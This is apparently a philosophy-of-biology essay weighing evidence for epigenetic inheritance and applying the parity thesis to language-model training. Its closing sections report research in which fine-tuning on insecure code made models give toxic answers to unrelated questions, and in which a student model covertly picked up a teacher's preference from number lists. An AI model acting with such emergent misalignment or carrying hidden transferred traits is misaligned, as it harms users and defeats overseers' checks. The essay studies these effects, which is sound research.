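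The crosses followed the silenced gene through two generations of seed. The 250 years since Linnaeus are not clear evidence of longer inheritance through seed. *DNA Methylation and the Evolution of Developmental Complexity in Plants* points out that fully peloric plants set little seed and can persist by sending up new shoots from their roots. Plants with a mixture of flowers are fertile and may keep producing the peloric form. A dwarf rice has a better documented history. According to *Molecular Mechanisms of Epigenetic Variation in Plants*, breeders have maintained it for more than 90 years, although its plants range from dwarf to normal.

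### Arabidopsis lines with nearly the same DNA

Wild plants differ in both DNA and methylation, so it is hard to separate their effects. French and Dutch biologists therefore bred lines of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed common in laboratories, that differ in methylation but hardly at all in sequence. They began with a plant that had lost much of its methylation because of a mutation in a gene called *DDM1*. They crossed it with a nearly identical plant that had normal methylation, crossed one of the offspring back to the normal line, and kept only descendants without the mutation. Many stretches of these plants' DNA still lacked methylation. The biologists then let more than 500 such lines fertilise themselves for six generations.

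*Assessing the Impact of Transgenerational Epigenetic Variation on Complex Traits* reported that many methylation differences between plant lines lasted at least eight generations, and that the heritability of flowering time and plant height was about 30 per cent. Researchers usually estimate heritability by growing lines side by side and measuring how much they differ. This method doesn't show whether the lines inherited those differences through DNA sequence or methylation, so in an ordinary population researchers would attribute any that came from methylation to DNA sequence.

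In 2014, Cortijo, Wardenaar and colleagues examined 123 of the lines to find out where the differences came from (*Mapping the Epigenetic Basis of Complex Traits*). They used as markers 126 regions where some lines had the normal parent's methylation and others had the mutant's. If lines with one state at a marker flower earlier than lines with the other, something at or near that marker probably affects flowering.

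| Trait | Regions found | Share of heritable variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowering time | 3 | 87% | 51% |
| Root length | 3 | 59% | 33% |

Plants with normal methylation at these markers flowered later and had longer roots. A second set of measurements for each trait confirmed all six regions. For flowering time, the second set came from plants grown in a field rather than a greenhouse.

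The main rival explanation involves transposons, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Methylation normally keeps them inactive, so some might have moved in the mutant ancestor, and the lines might have inherited the resulting insertions along with the missing methylation. Cortijo and colleagues sequenced 52 of the lines and tested another 27, and found four shared insertions in the relevant regions. Some were associated with the traits, but much more weakly than the methylation markers. The researchers then made a new cross and selected the plants with the longest and shortest roots. None had the shared insertions, yet root length was still associated with methylation.

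This is strong evidence, because the original mutation was gone and the most likely kind of new DNA didn't explain the result. Its main weakness is that nobody knows which methylation changes matter. The regions linked to flowering time contain 325 candidate changes, and those linked to root length contain 506. None of these changes is in an obvious gene for either trait.

In August 2026, Faburrieta, López Ruiz and colleagues published a close repeat of the flowering experiment, *Partial Reproducibility and Pleiotropic Epigenetic QTLs in Arabidopsis Recombinant Inbred Lines*. They grew about five plants from each of the 123 lines, using sibling seeds of the same generation. They again found two of the three regions, on chromosomes 1 and 4, and a new one on chromosome 2. The effect of the third region, on chromosome 5, fell short of significance. They estimate that their experiment had a 56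 per cent chance of detecting the effect on chromosome 5, and that the 2014 data had about a 6 per cent chance of detecting the one on chromosome 2. Both estimates assume that the measured effects were accurate. The results could therefore differ because the samples were small, because methylation had changed in some seeds, or because growing conditions differed.

The figure of 87 per cent is a share of the heritable variation in lines that researchers bred to have almost no DNA differences, so it doesn't show how much methylation contributes among wild plants. *Comparison of the Relative Potential for Epigenetic and Genetic Variation* reports that methylation in the same lines accounted for 10 to 13 per cent of the variation in glucosinolates, defensive compounds that make mustard taste sharp. In populations with ordinary genetic variation, DNA accounted for roughly 30 to 80 per cent. But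 Cortijo and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the heritable methylation differences in their lines overlapped with regions where wild strains differ, so such differences aren't confined to the descendants of a laboratory mutant.

It is less certain whether selection can act on inherited differences that lie outside the DNA sequence. In another experiment, researchers grew two *Arabidopsis* genotypes for five generations in a rapidly changing environment that simulated natural selection. The selected plants came to differ from their genetically near-identical ancestors in flowering time and shape, and the differences lasted for at least two or three generations after selection stopped. The researchers detected no consistent genetic changes, but they may have missed small ones.

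### Why mammals are a hard case

Early in development, plants do not separate the cells that form the body from those that form the next generation, so a change in a growing shoot can end up in a flower and then in a seed. Mammals set aside their germ cells early and then remove most of the methylation from them. A second round of removal follows in the early embryo. *Epigenetic regulation in early embryogenesis* calls this reprogramming the major obstacle to epigenetic inheritance in mammals, since it also removes most of the chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA.

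Some methylation escapes the usual removal, and the best-known example comes from a strain of mice with a transposon next to *Agouti*, a gene that affects coat colour. *From Lineage to Longevity* explains that the colour varies with methylation of the transposon, which can avoid being removed. The transposon is inherited DNA, so the strain's variable colour has a genetic cause, but a difference in colour between two genetically identical mice of the strain does not. The case shows that removal doesn't always prevent methylation from being inherited, though the example relies on an unusual piece of DNA.

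### Licking in rats

Parents can also influence their young without using the germ line. The neuroscientist Michael Meaney noticed that some rat mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others. According to the summary in *Epigenetic changes in the estrogen receptor α gene promoter*, the pups of high-licking mothers respond less strongly to stress as adults, and the daughters lick their own pups more.

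To test whether this was ordinary genetic inheritance, researchers exchanged pups at birth. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* describes how Meaney and Paul Plotsky placed pups from the same litter with different kinds of mother. The pups came to resemble the mothers that raised them. Unlike the fire ant experiment, this one makes a hidden genetic explanation unlikely, because a daughter behaves like her foster mother despite having none of her genes. She then gives her own pups the kind of care she received.

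In 2004 Meaney, the molecular biologist Moshe Szyf and their colleagues proposed a mechanism in a paper that *The social brain meets the reactive genome* describes as almost an icon of its field. Pups that were licked little had different methylation on the gene for a stress-hormone receptor in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and emotion. The difference appears in the first week of life and lasts into adulthood. *Biological Embedding of Early-Life Adversity and a Scoping Review of the Evidence* reports that researchers reversed the effects by giving the pups to a high-licking mother or by using a drug that reversed the methylation changes.

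The fostering result is much better evidence for the role of care than for that of methylation. A drug that changes methylation at one gene is likely to affect others, so a rat's calmer response doesn't show which change caused it. Later studies, many from Meaney's group, reported similar effects of maternal care, which strengthens the behavioural finding more than the proposed mechanism. The comparison also relies on mothers at the extremes of care, and most mothers fall between them.

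A different receptor gene may explain how mothers pass their level of licking to their daughters. *Environmental influences on the female epigenome and behavior* describes higher methylation of an oestrogen-receptor gene in low-licking mothers, in a brain region that affects maternal behaviour. The gene was also less active in their daughters, unless a high-licking mother raised them. Each generation of mothers produces these marks again in its pups rather than passing them on through the egg, which is close to Oyama's claim that organisms reconstruct their resemblance to their parents.

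This also makes the inheritance fragile. A single fostering can end it, and daughters of low-licking mothers licked more if they had a richer social life after weaning. The difference can last for any number of generations if each one repeats the same care, but this is not a measured duration.

### Methylation edited into mice

In 2023 Takahashi and colleagues tested whether mammals could inherit methylation that experimenters had added. They worked with CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the base C is often followed by G. These islands often lie at the start of genes and are usually unmethylated. In mouse stem cells, the researchers inserted a long piece of DNA in which C is never followed by G into the islands of two genes, *Ankrd26* and *Ldlr*. The cells responded by methylating the islands. The methylation remained after the researchers cut out the inserted DNA, and they then bred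 mice from the edited cells.

Silencing *Ankrd26* made the mice obese, and silencing *Ldlr* gave them high cholesterol. *Transgenerational Epigenetic DNA Methylation Editing and Human Disease* reports that the added methylation did not decline until the fourth generation for *Ankrd26* and the sixth for *Ldlr*. This is well beyond what exposure in the womb could explain.

The germ cells removed the methylation as usual, however, and it returned later in development, so something else must have preserved the difference while the methylation was absent. One candidate is a chemical mark on the packaging proteins, which the researchers found at higher levels in the affected regions. *Epigenetics, cryptorchidism, and infertility* describes the factors behind this memory as still unidentified.

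For parity, it doesn't matter whether the carrier is methylation or a mark on proteins, provided it isn't DNA. But until someone identifies the carrier, a small DNA change remains possible. *Genetic confounds of transgenerational epigenetic inheritance in mice* praises the experiment's design for reducing this risk, but argues that the experiment does not conclusively exclude genetic changes introduced during the editing and passed on with the methylation.

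The geneticists Bernhard Horsthemke and Adrian Bird also questioned the interpretation in *Loss of CpG island immunity to DNA methylation induced by mutation*. As the title indicates, the methylation began with a change to the DNA, though a temporary one. That alone doesn't disqualify the case, because the *Arabidopsis* lines also began with a mutation that later generations lacked. *Phylo-Epigenetics in Phylogeny Analyses and Evolution* reports their more serious reservation, that nobody has established whether the result is relevant to methylation differences that arise naturally. The experiment inserted a long piece of DNA into a CpG island and then removed it, which no ordinary diet or stress does.

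### What recent reviews accept

The cautious view of inheritance beyond the DNA sequence in mammals has changed little since. Belton and Kelsey (2025), in *Mediators of maternal intergenerational epigenetic inheritance in mammals*, examine claims that a mother's diet or other conditions before conception affect her offspring, and conclude that in most cases nobody has established the mechanism. They also find that imprinted genes, whose activity depends on which parent they came from, seem to resist changes in the parents' environment. Imprinted genes are the clearest proof that methylation from eggs and sperm can affect offspring, so if the environment rarely alters their methylation, biologists need direct evidence that it alters methylation elsewhere.

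*The Evolutionary Misfit* is more sympathetic, but it places the most robust demonstrations outside mammals. Much of the human evidence concerns people whose parents lived through famine or persecution, and often covers only children or grandchildren. Families also share food, stories and money, and researchers can't separate out these influences by moving children between families, as they can with rat pups.

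Studies of toxic chemicals in rodents follow effects over more generations. *Adaptation and changing phenotypes through transgenerational epigenetics* discusses an experiment in which researchers exposed four successive generations. Descendants without direct exposure had more disease, but the regions of altered methylation in sperm overlapped little among the exposed generations. The disease may have been inherited, though these changing patterns make it hard to identify any particular mark as the carrier. The report of inheritance over five generations in sheep is a more direct claim about persistence. However, sheep usually differ from one another in DNA far more than inbred laboratory animals do, so researchers have more genetic differences to rule out.

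### How much passes the test

The *Arabidopsis* methylation differences meet all four conditions for at least eight generations. Toadflax probably meets them for two generations of seed, though a DNA variant may make silencing more likely. Rat licking meets them if one counts a difference that each generation has to produce again, but mothers don't pass the brain methylation itself to their daughters. The edited mice provisionally meet them for about four to six generations. The fire ant colonies don't meet them.

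These results refute the claim that organisms can inherit only differences in DNA. They give less support to the idea that non-genetic inheritance matters as much as genetic inheritance in evolution. The inherited differences lasted at least eight generations, and Cortijo and colleagues cite estimates that clusters of methylated bases change spontaneously at rates similar to those of DNA mutation. But other marks are much less stable, which limits the adaptations that selection could produce from them.

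The *Arabidopsis* lines count against Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's view that methylation has too few possible states for unlimited heredity. Different lines inherited different combinations of the 126 markers. Neighbouring markers usually pass to offspring together, so a few generations of breeding produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Even so, the number of possible states does not limit heredity through methylation, at least in plants.

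Methylation is the non-genetic factor most closely tied to DNA, because offspring inherit the marks along with the chromosomes that carry them. Someone who thinks genes have special status could extend that status to DNA's chemical marks. This would accommodate inherited methylation in plants, but not the effects of mother rats licking their pups.

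## The same question about a training loss, 2020 to 2026

People who work with artificial intelligence have a similar dispute about whether one cause deserves special status. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets most of its training by predicting text, and many people conclude that predicting text is all it ever does. They single out the loss from the other ingredients of training, much as defenders of gene privilege single out DNA.

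Engineers first divide the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of N tokens, the training loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The sum runs over every position t, and p_θ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If a model assigns the three tokens of a short text probabilities of ½, ¼ and ½, their scores are 1, 2 and 1 bits, and the loss is the average, about 1.33 bits. A training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes the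 result as an approximation to the probabilities with which tokens follow one another in language.

Pretraining adjusted such a model's weights only to lower this loss, and in use the model still outputs only probabilities for the next token. Some people conclude that it "only predicts the next token", so its answers, jokes and plans are really predictions of text, and it is a mistake to credit it with anything more.

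One can accept both facts without dismissing the model. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models and finds it noteworthy that predicting tokens is enough to solve new reasoning problems. The philosophers object to the word "just". They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but can't help with whisking an egg.

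They compare this reduction with the gene's-eye view of evolution, and cite Oyama for the point that organisms need much more than genes. But their argument is about levels of explanation, and they don't ask whether the loss is on a par with the other ingredients of training. Nobody seems to have applied DST to that question, so the application here goes beyond anything DST's supporters have claimed.

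### What would count as a gene?

Published comparisons between training and biology disagree about what corresponds to genes. In *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology*, Wang (2020) classifies a network's architecture (the arrangement of its parts and connections) as nature, along with some of the settings that govern training and, to a large degree, the network's initial weights, and classifies training on data as nurture. The division seems reasonable because engineers usually choose the architecture before training starts.

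But Wang also describes an experiment in which data shaped a network's structure. Researchers normally adapt a pretrained model to a new task by adjusting its weights. In this experiment they instead used the data to choose which connections to delete, and left the remaining weights unchanged. On a test of recognising paraphrases, a model called BERT scored 0.90 after the deletions and 0.89 after ordinary training, where 1 is a perfect score. If data can shape a network's structure as effectively as it shapes the weights, structure isn't purely a product of nature.

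In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) place the boundary between genotype and development earlier. They treat the written description of an algorithm as its genotype and use "development" for everything that turns the description into a trained model, including writing the code, running it and training. They admit that nobody has yet identified the field's genes, which they think are not simply the code or the text of papers.

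One of Kaznatcheev and Kording's examples, the learning rate, is hard to reconcile with any fixed line between genetic and developmental control. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step of training. Scientists once had to choose it by hand, but a program can now search for a good value. Kaznatcheev and Kording describe this as a move from genetic to developmental control, yet a given learning rate has the same effect on training whether a person or a program chose it. This fits the no-dichotomies version of parity, since the same factor can fall on either side of the line.

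Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose building artificial agents with two loops of learning. In the inner loop, which they compare to development, an agent learns from its surroundings during its lifetime. The outer loop adjusts each new agent's starting parameters, which they liken to a genetic code, to improve what they call a fitness function, a score measured at the end of a lifetime. Their scheme has more than one objective, and only the outer one corresponds to natural selection. A next-token loss used during a lifetime would be part of what the genetic code sets up.

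Others compare training itself to evolution. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, points out that networks usually start from random weights, while animals inherit much of their brain's wiring. He suggests that training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro likewise describe the training of language models as greatly accelerated evolution, not learning. Mitchell and Cheney made the comparison in reverse, describing evolution as having trained the genome. If the comparison holds, a model's trained weights are its counterpart to DNA.

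The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the companies that design AI models to evolution. It also compares next-token prediction to predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by trying to predict its next sensory input.

| Comparison | Counterpart of genes | Counterpart of development | What this implies about the next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
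| Wang | Architecture, starting weights, some settings | Training on data | It is part of learning |
| Kaznatcheev and Kording | Something like the written description | Coding, running and training | It belongs to the description |
| Dupoux and colleagues | Parameters from which an agent starts | Learning during one lifetime | The genes set it up; a separate score acts as fitness |
| Hernandez-Garcia; van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro | The trained weights, by implication | Whatever happens after training | It is what selection favours |
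| Astral Codex Ten | The design chosen by the company | Learning by prediction | It resembles the brain's own learning rule |

The training loss resembles a selection criterion more than a gene. A gene is present in nearly every cell and keeps acting throughout life, whereas a finished model contains no copy of the loss and runs without it. During training, the loss ranks ways of predicting, much as survival and reproduction rank variants of an organism.

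Griffiths and Gray were comparing the resources that build an organism. Selection isn't one of them, so the parity thesis wouldn't apply to the loss if the loss were only a selection criterion. But a training program calculates the loss and uses it to change every weight in a single model thousands of times, whereas natural selection doesn't calculate a score and use it to alter an individual animal. The loss is therefore also one of the causes that build the model, and one can compare it with the data, the architecture, the starting weights and the deployment context.

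### Changing the data or the architecture

Engineers can do something that biologists can't, which is to build the same individual again from scratch with one ingredient changed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used this method to find out what affects the relation between a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at various points in training. For models with the same training data, the two losses lay close to a curve of the form

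L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on those data could reach, and K and κ are numbers fitted to the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that κ is 1 and both E terms are 0.5, while K is 1 for models trained on one body of text and 1.5 for those trained on another. Two models that both reach a loss of 0.9 on the same ordinary text will then have losses of 0.9 and 1.1 on the test, so the loss on ordinary text alone is not enough to tell them apart.

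Changing the training data shifted the real curves substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted them slightly. Changing the architecture hardly moved them, even between models as different as Llama, which can look back at each earlier token, and Mamba, which carries forward a running summary. Changing the model's size or the training settings had little or no effect.

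All these models had the same kind of loss, so the experiment is good evidence that a training loss alone doesn't adequately describe a model, but weaker evidence that architecture is unimportant. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured losses, not how models behave in conversation, and an architecture that leaves the curve unchanged may still affect how much computation a model needs to reach a given point on it. They also compared only architectures that already worked well. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a model able to use only the previous token would be poor at answering questions or telling stories, and better data could hardly make up for that.

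So the result shows that data and architecture differed in the size of their effects. But supporters of parity never claimed that all resources matter equally, and a different range of architectures could have given a different ranking.

### The same code with a different request

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material, such as for a computer security class.

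The comparison between the two sets of insecure code is the most useful one here. Both sets had the same loss and the same kind of flawed code, so neither explains why only one set made the models troubling. Fine-tuning of this kind usually computes the loss only on the tokens of the assistant's reply, and if so, the models were even scored on the same sort of text. The sets differed in the request that came before the reply. What insecure code teaches a model therefore depends on the conversation around it, just as what thyroid hormone does to a tadpole depends on which tissue it reaches.

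Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger dependence, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues explain how it works in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student is then sometimes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal, although its training examples never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues reported that this didn't happen when teacher and student came from different base models. If so, the preference can't be in the numbers alone, because their effect depends on the weights the student starts with.

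Nief and colleagues found that the training method matters too. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small adjustable correction. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at all. Transfer was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead. It occurred in Google's Gemma but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

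They also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction given before a conversation, which often includes the model's name. The table shows the percentage of a student's answers that mentioned wolves after training, at a LoRA rank of 32, on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9 per cent.

| Name in the prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
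|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The student trained as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in nearly every answer when tested under that name, and almost never when tested as Qwen. Like Lewontin's plants, it has no single level of the trait to attribute to its training, because its behaviour depends on the training and test conditions together. A researcher who had tried only the empty prompt would have thought the training had very little effect.

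Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA settings and context. This isn't settled, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues first found the effect most reliably. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) still treats it as a real form of transmission, and finds that related traits cluster in how they transfer. Fragility would make subliminal learning a poor way to pass traits between models, but it wouldn't weaken it as an example of causal dependence, since the effect vanishes when any of several conditions changes while the loss stays the same.

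### One model with two kinds of memory

How a model is deployed can change its behaviour without further training. Suppose a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "sofa" a probability of 0.4 after a certain phrase. Software that always picks the most likely token will print "mat" every time, while software that samples according to the probabilities will print "sofa" 40 per cent of the time. Lin therefore distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from the samples people see. He adds that one pretrained model can support quite different systems, depending on the tools, memory and instructions around it.

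A large effect of this kind appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested Astra with two harnesses, programs that show the model the game and carry out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

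Those two figures come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, so it is fairer to compare scores at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two harnesses is large at every reasoning effort setting and smallest at the highest. Changing the effort moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the other, so how much effort matters depends on the harness. Astra's training doesn't explain the gap, because both columns show the same trained model.

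However, the harness alone isn't enough to win the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Astra's scores above come from different games, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Sol was still far from solving everything. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for a low score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's claim that the memory settings matter.

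OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, whereas the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each move. The official test is therefore somewhat like a deprivation experiment, because a model may rely on the memory it had in training, much as Lehrman's animals relied on their usual surroundings. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it can compare models from different companies only if they all play under the same conditions. It now publishes both scores.

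### How much the loss explains

An actual difference maker, in Waters's sense, accounts for differences in a real population. The loss does badly by this test because it explains none of the differences among models pretrained on the same loss. The baseball model differs from the baking model because of its data, and Astra differs between two harnesses because of its memory.

This is true of the loss as a formula. The formula does give different numbers for different models, and a lower number usually goes with better performance. But the number measures how well a model predicts a particular text, so an engineer could lower it by choosing an easier text, without changing the model.

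The result also depends on which models one compares. If some have been further trained with reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts the weights to increase a reward, the training objective varies across the population and explains part of the difference. Northcott's complaint about the choice of population therefore applies here too.

Causal specificity is the degree to which different states of a cause lead to different effects. The training data seem to have more of it than the loss, because engineers choose among a few common pretraining objectives but countless possible collections of text. In principle, however, they could vary the loss just as finely by multiplying each document's contribution by its own number. Multiplying by 0 would have the same effect as removing the document, and multiplying by 2 the same effect as including it twice.

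Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did something like this in an experiment on subliminal learning, cited by Nief and colleagues. They identified the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed and left them out of the training signal. The student no longer acquired the teacher's preference. One could call this a change in the loss or in the data, and nothing in the experiment favours either description. The experiment is better support for parity than the low score on Waters's test, because it doesn't depend on choosing models that all share one loss.

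### The case for privileging the loss

A defender of the loss can reply that it determines which predictions are best. Suppose that in the training text "mat" follows a certain phrase 60 per cent of the time and "sofa" 40 per cent. If the model gives "mat" a probability of q, and "sofa" the rest, its average loss at that point is

−0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂ (1 − q)

This is 1 bit when q is 0.5, about 0.97 when q is 0.6, and 1.42 when q is 0.9. The lowest value is at 0.6, the actual frequency of "mat". For any text, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A loss that counted only wrong first guesses would be equally low for any q above 0.5. Rewarding the model only for "sofa" would push q towards 0. The loss therefore affects what the model learns, not just whether it learns, so it is an instructive cause in the embryologist's sense, unlike a supply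 of electricity.

The loss may also explain what models have in common. Waters's test applies only to differences, so it can't detect this, just as it couldn't detect what poly-U did in Matthaei and Nirenberg's experiment. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text lie on nearly the same curve, presumably in part because they share an objective.

Replacing the objective changes behaviour as well. Lin describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which follows pretraining and uses a reward based on people's preferences. It alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it can't be removed like a filter to leave a neutral predictor. The model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but they no longer estimate how a text would continue, because training has shifted them towards replies that people prefer. "Next-token predictor" then describes the form of the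 output and the first stage of training, but not what the later stage favoured.

These are good reasons to give the loss a distinctive role, but they don't make it the sole source of behaviour. If "sofa" were the more frequent word, the same formula would give a best q of 0.4, so the best prediction depends on the data as well as the loss. The training frequencies also don't determine what a model will do with a kind of text that wasn't in its training data. Besides the loss, models share a training method and a great deal of human writing. To find out how much of their similarity is due to the loss, researchers would have to vary it and keep the rest the same.

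The usual move to reinforcement learning does change a model's behaviour, but it isn't such an experiment because several things change at once. It adds people's judgements and the model's own replies as data, and it starts from weights that next-token training has already shaped.

Griffiths and Knight held that doing a distinctive job doesn't make DNA the controller of development, and one can say the same of the loss in training. The loss sets the standard for comparing one set of weights with another during training. No other ingredient does quite that, except where engineers achieve the same effect by selecting the data.

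### Where the comparison fails

DST is a theory about organisms that reproduce. A language model has no life cycle that gives rise to another, so Griffiths and Gray's evolutionary criterion can't determine whether a training document or a system prompt belongs to its developmental system. Without the criterion, the system includes everything that affects the model's output. That would include Elvis Presley, whom the criterion had excluded, because his lyrics are in the training text.

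Kaznatcheev and Kording do find variation, inheritance and differential survival in machine learning, but in the population of algorithms that researchers publish. A technique becomes more common because people read about it and reuse it. Subliminal learning looks more like inheritance between models, but engineers arrange each step, and the student model doesn't go on to train students of its own.

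Training also differs from biological development because it involves engineers. Oyama objected to an imaginary little person in the gene, but in training real people choose the loss, write the code and want a certain result, so the training code is literally a program. Their plan still doesn't contain the model's behaviour in advance, which is why OpenAI could be puzzled by Sol's low scores.

A model's training and use are also more separate than the stages of a life. Dupoux and colleagues point out that current models learn essentially nothing after deployment, whereas a child learns and acts at the same time. Hearing their own calls changed how Gottlieb's ducklings developed. A harness can give Astra a record of its earlier moves, but it doesn't change the weights, and the record doesn't carry over to a new game unless someone saves it. An embryo's surroundings can change the organism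 that later responds to them. This is central to Oyama's view of development, and it usually doesn't happen to a deployed model.

### Causes, goals and understanding

If parity holds among the ingredients of training, it is a mistake to explain a model's behaviour by its loss alone. That removes one reason for denying that the model understands anything, the inference from its loss to what it "really" does, but it gives no reason to think the model does understand. A weather forecast also depends on data, equations and the computer that runs them, and nobody infers from this that the forecasting system understands rain.

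A model trained to reduce its loss need not have low loss as a goal, or any goal. Astral Codex Ten compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who reproduced. Someone doing a sum still isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use a brain shaped by natural selection to take a vow of celibacy.

The post also describes research by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and makes the comparison it needs by, in effect, rotating such curves. The loss formula has no term for curves or counting. This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce a mechanism more elaborate than a table of which token usually follows which. But it concerns one narrow skill, and a device could count characters this way without understanding the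 text.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning gives a model the function of answering questions, because its makers optimise it for answers. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer improved it for play. The argument is persuasive for a finished chatbot, but it gives no reason to think a model with only next-token pretraining has that function. Having a function also doesn't imply having a goal, since Play-Doh functions as a toy without having any goals.

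The loss may matter more to what a model's internal states mean than it does as a cause. Teleosemantics ties meaning to selection, and training is a kind of selection. But the states needn't be about the loss, just as Shea's horsefly gene isn't about survival. A state inside Claude might represent the length of a line because tracking length improved Claude's predictions. This argument assumes teleosemantics, and even someone who accepts that theory would have to show that the state meets Shea's other conditions.

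Betley and colleagues gave the name "emergent misalignment" to their result with insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change in the model as an erosion of earlier safety training, which doesn't require a new goal. Still, this is the experiment that people are most likely to explain in terms of goals, for example by saying that the model concluded it was malicious and began to act accordingly. To find out whether the model has a new goal, researchers would have to test whether it pursues the same end in different situations and changes its methods when the first ones fail.
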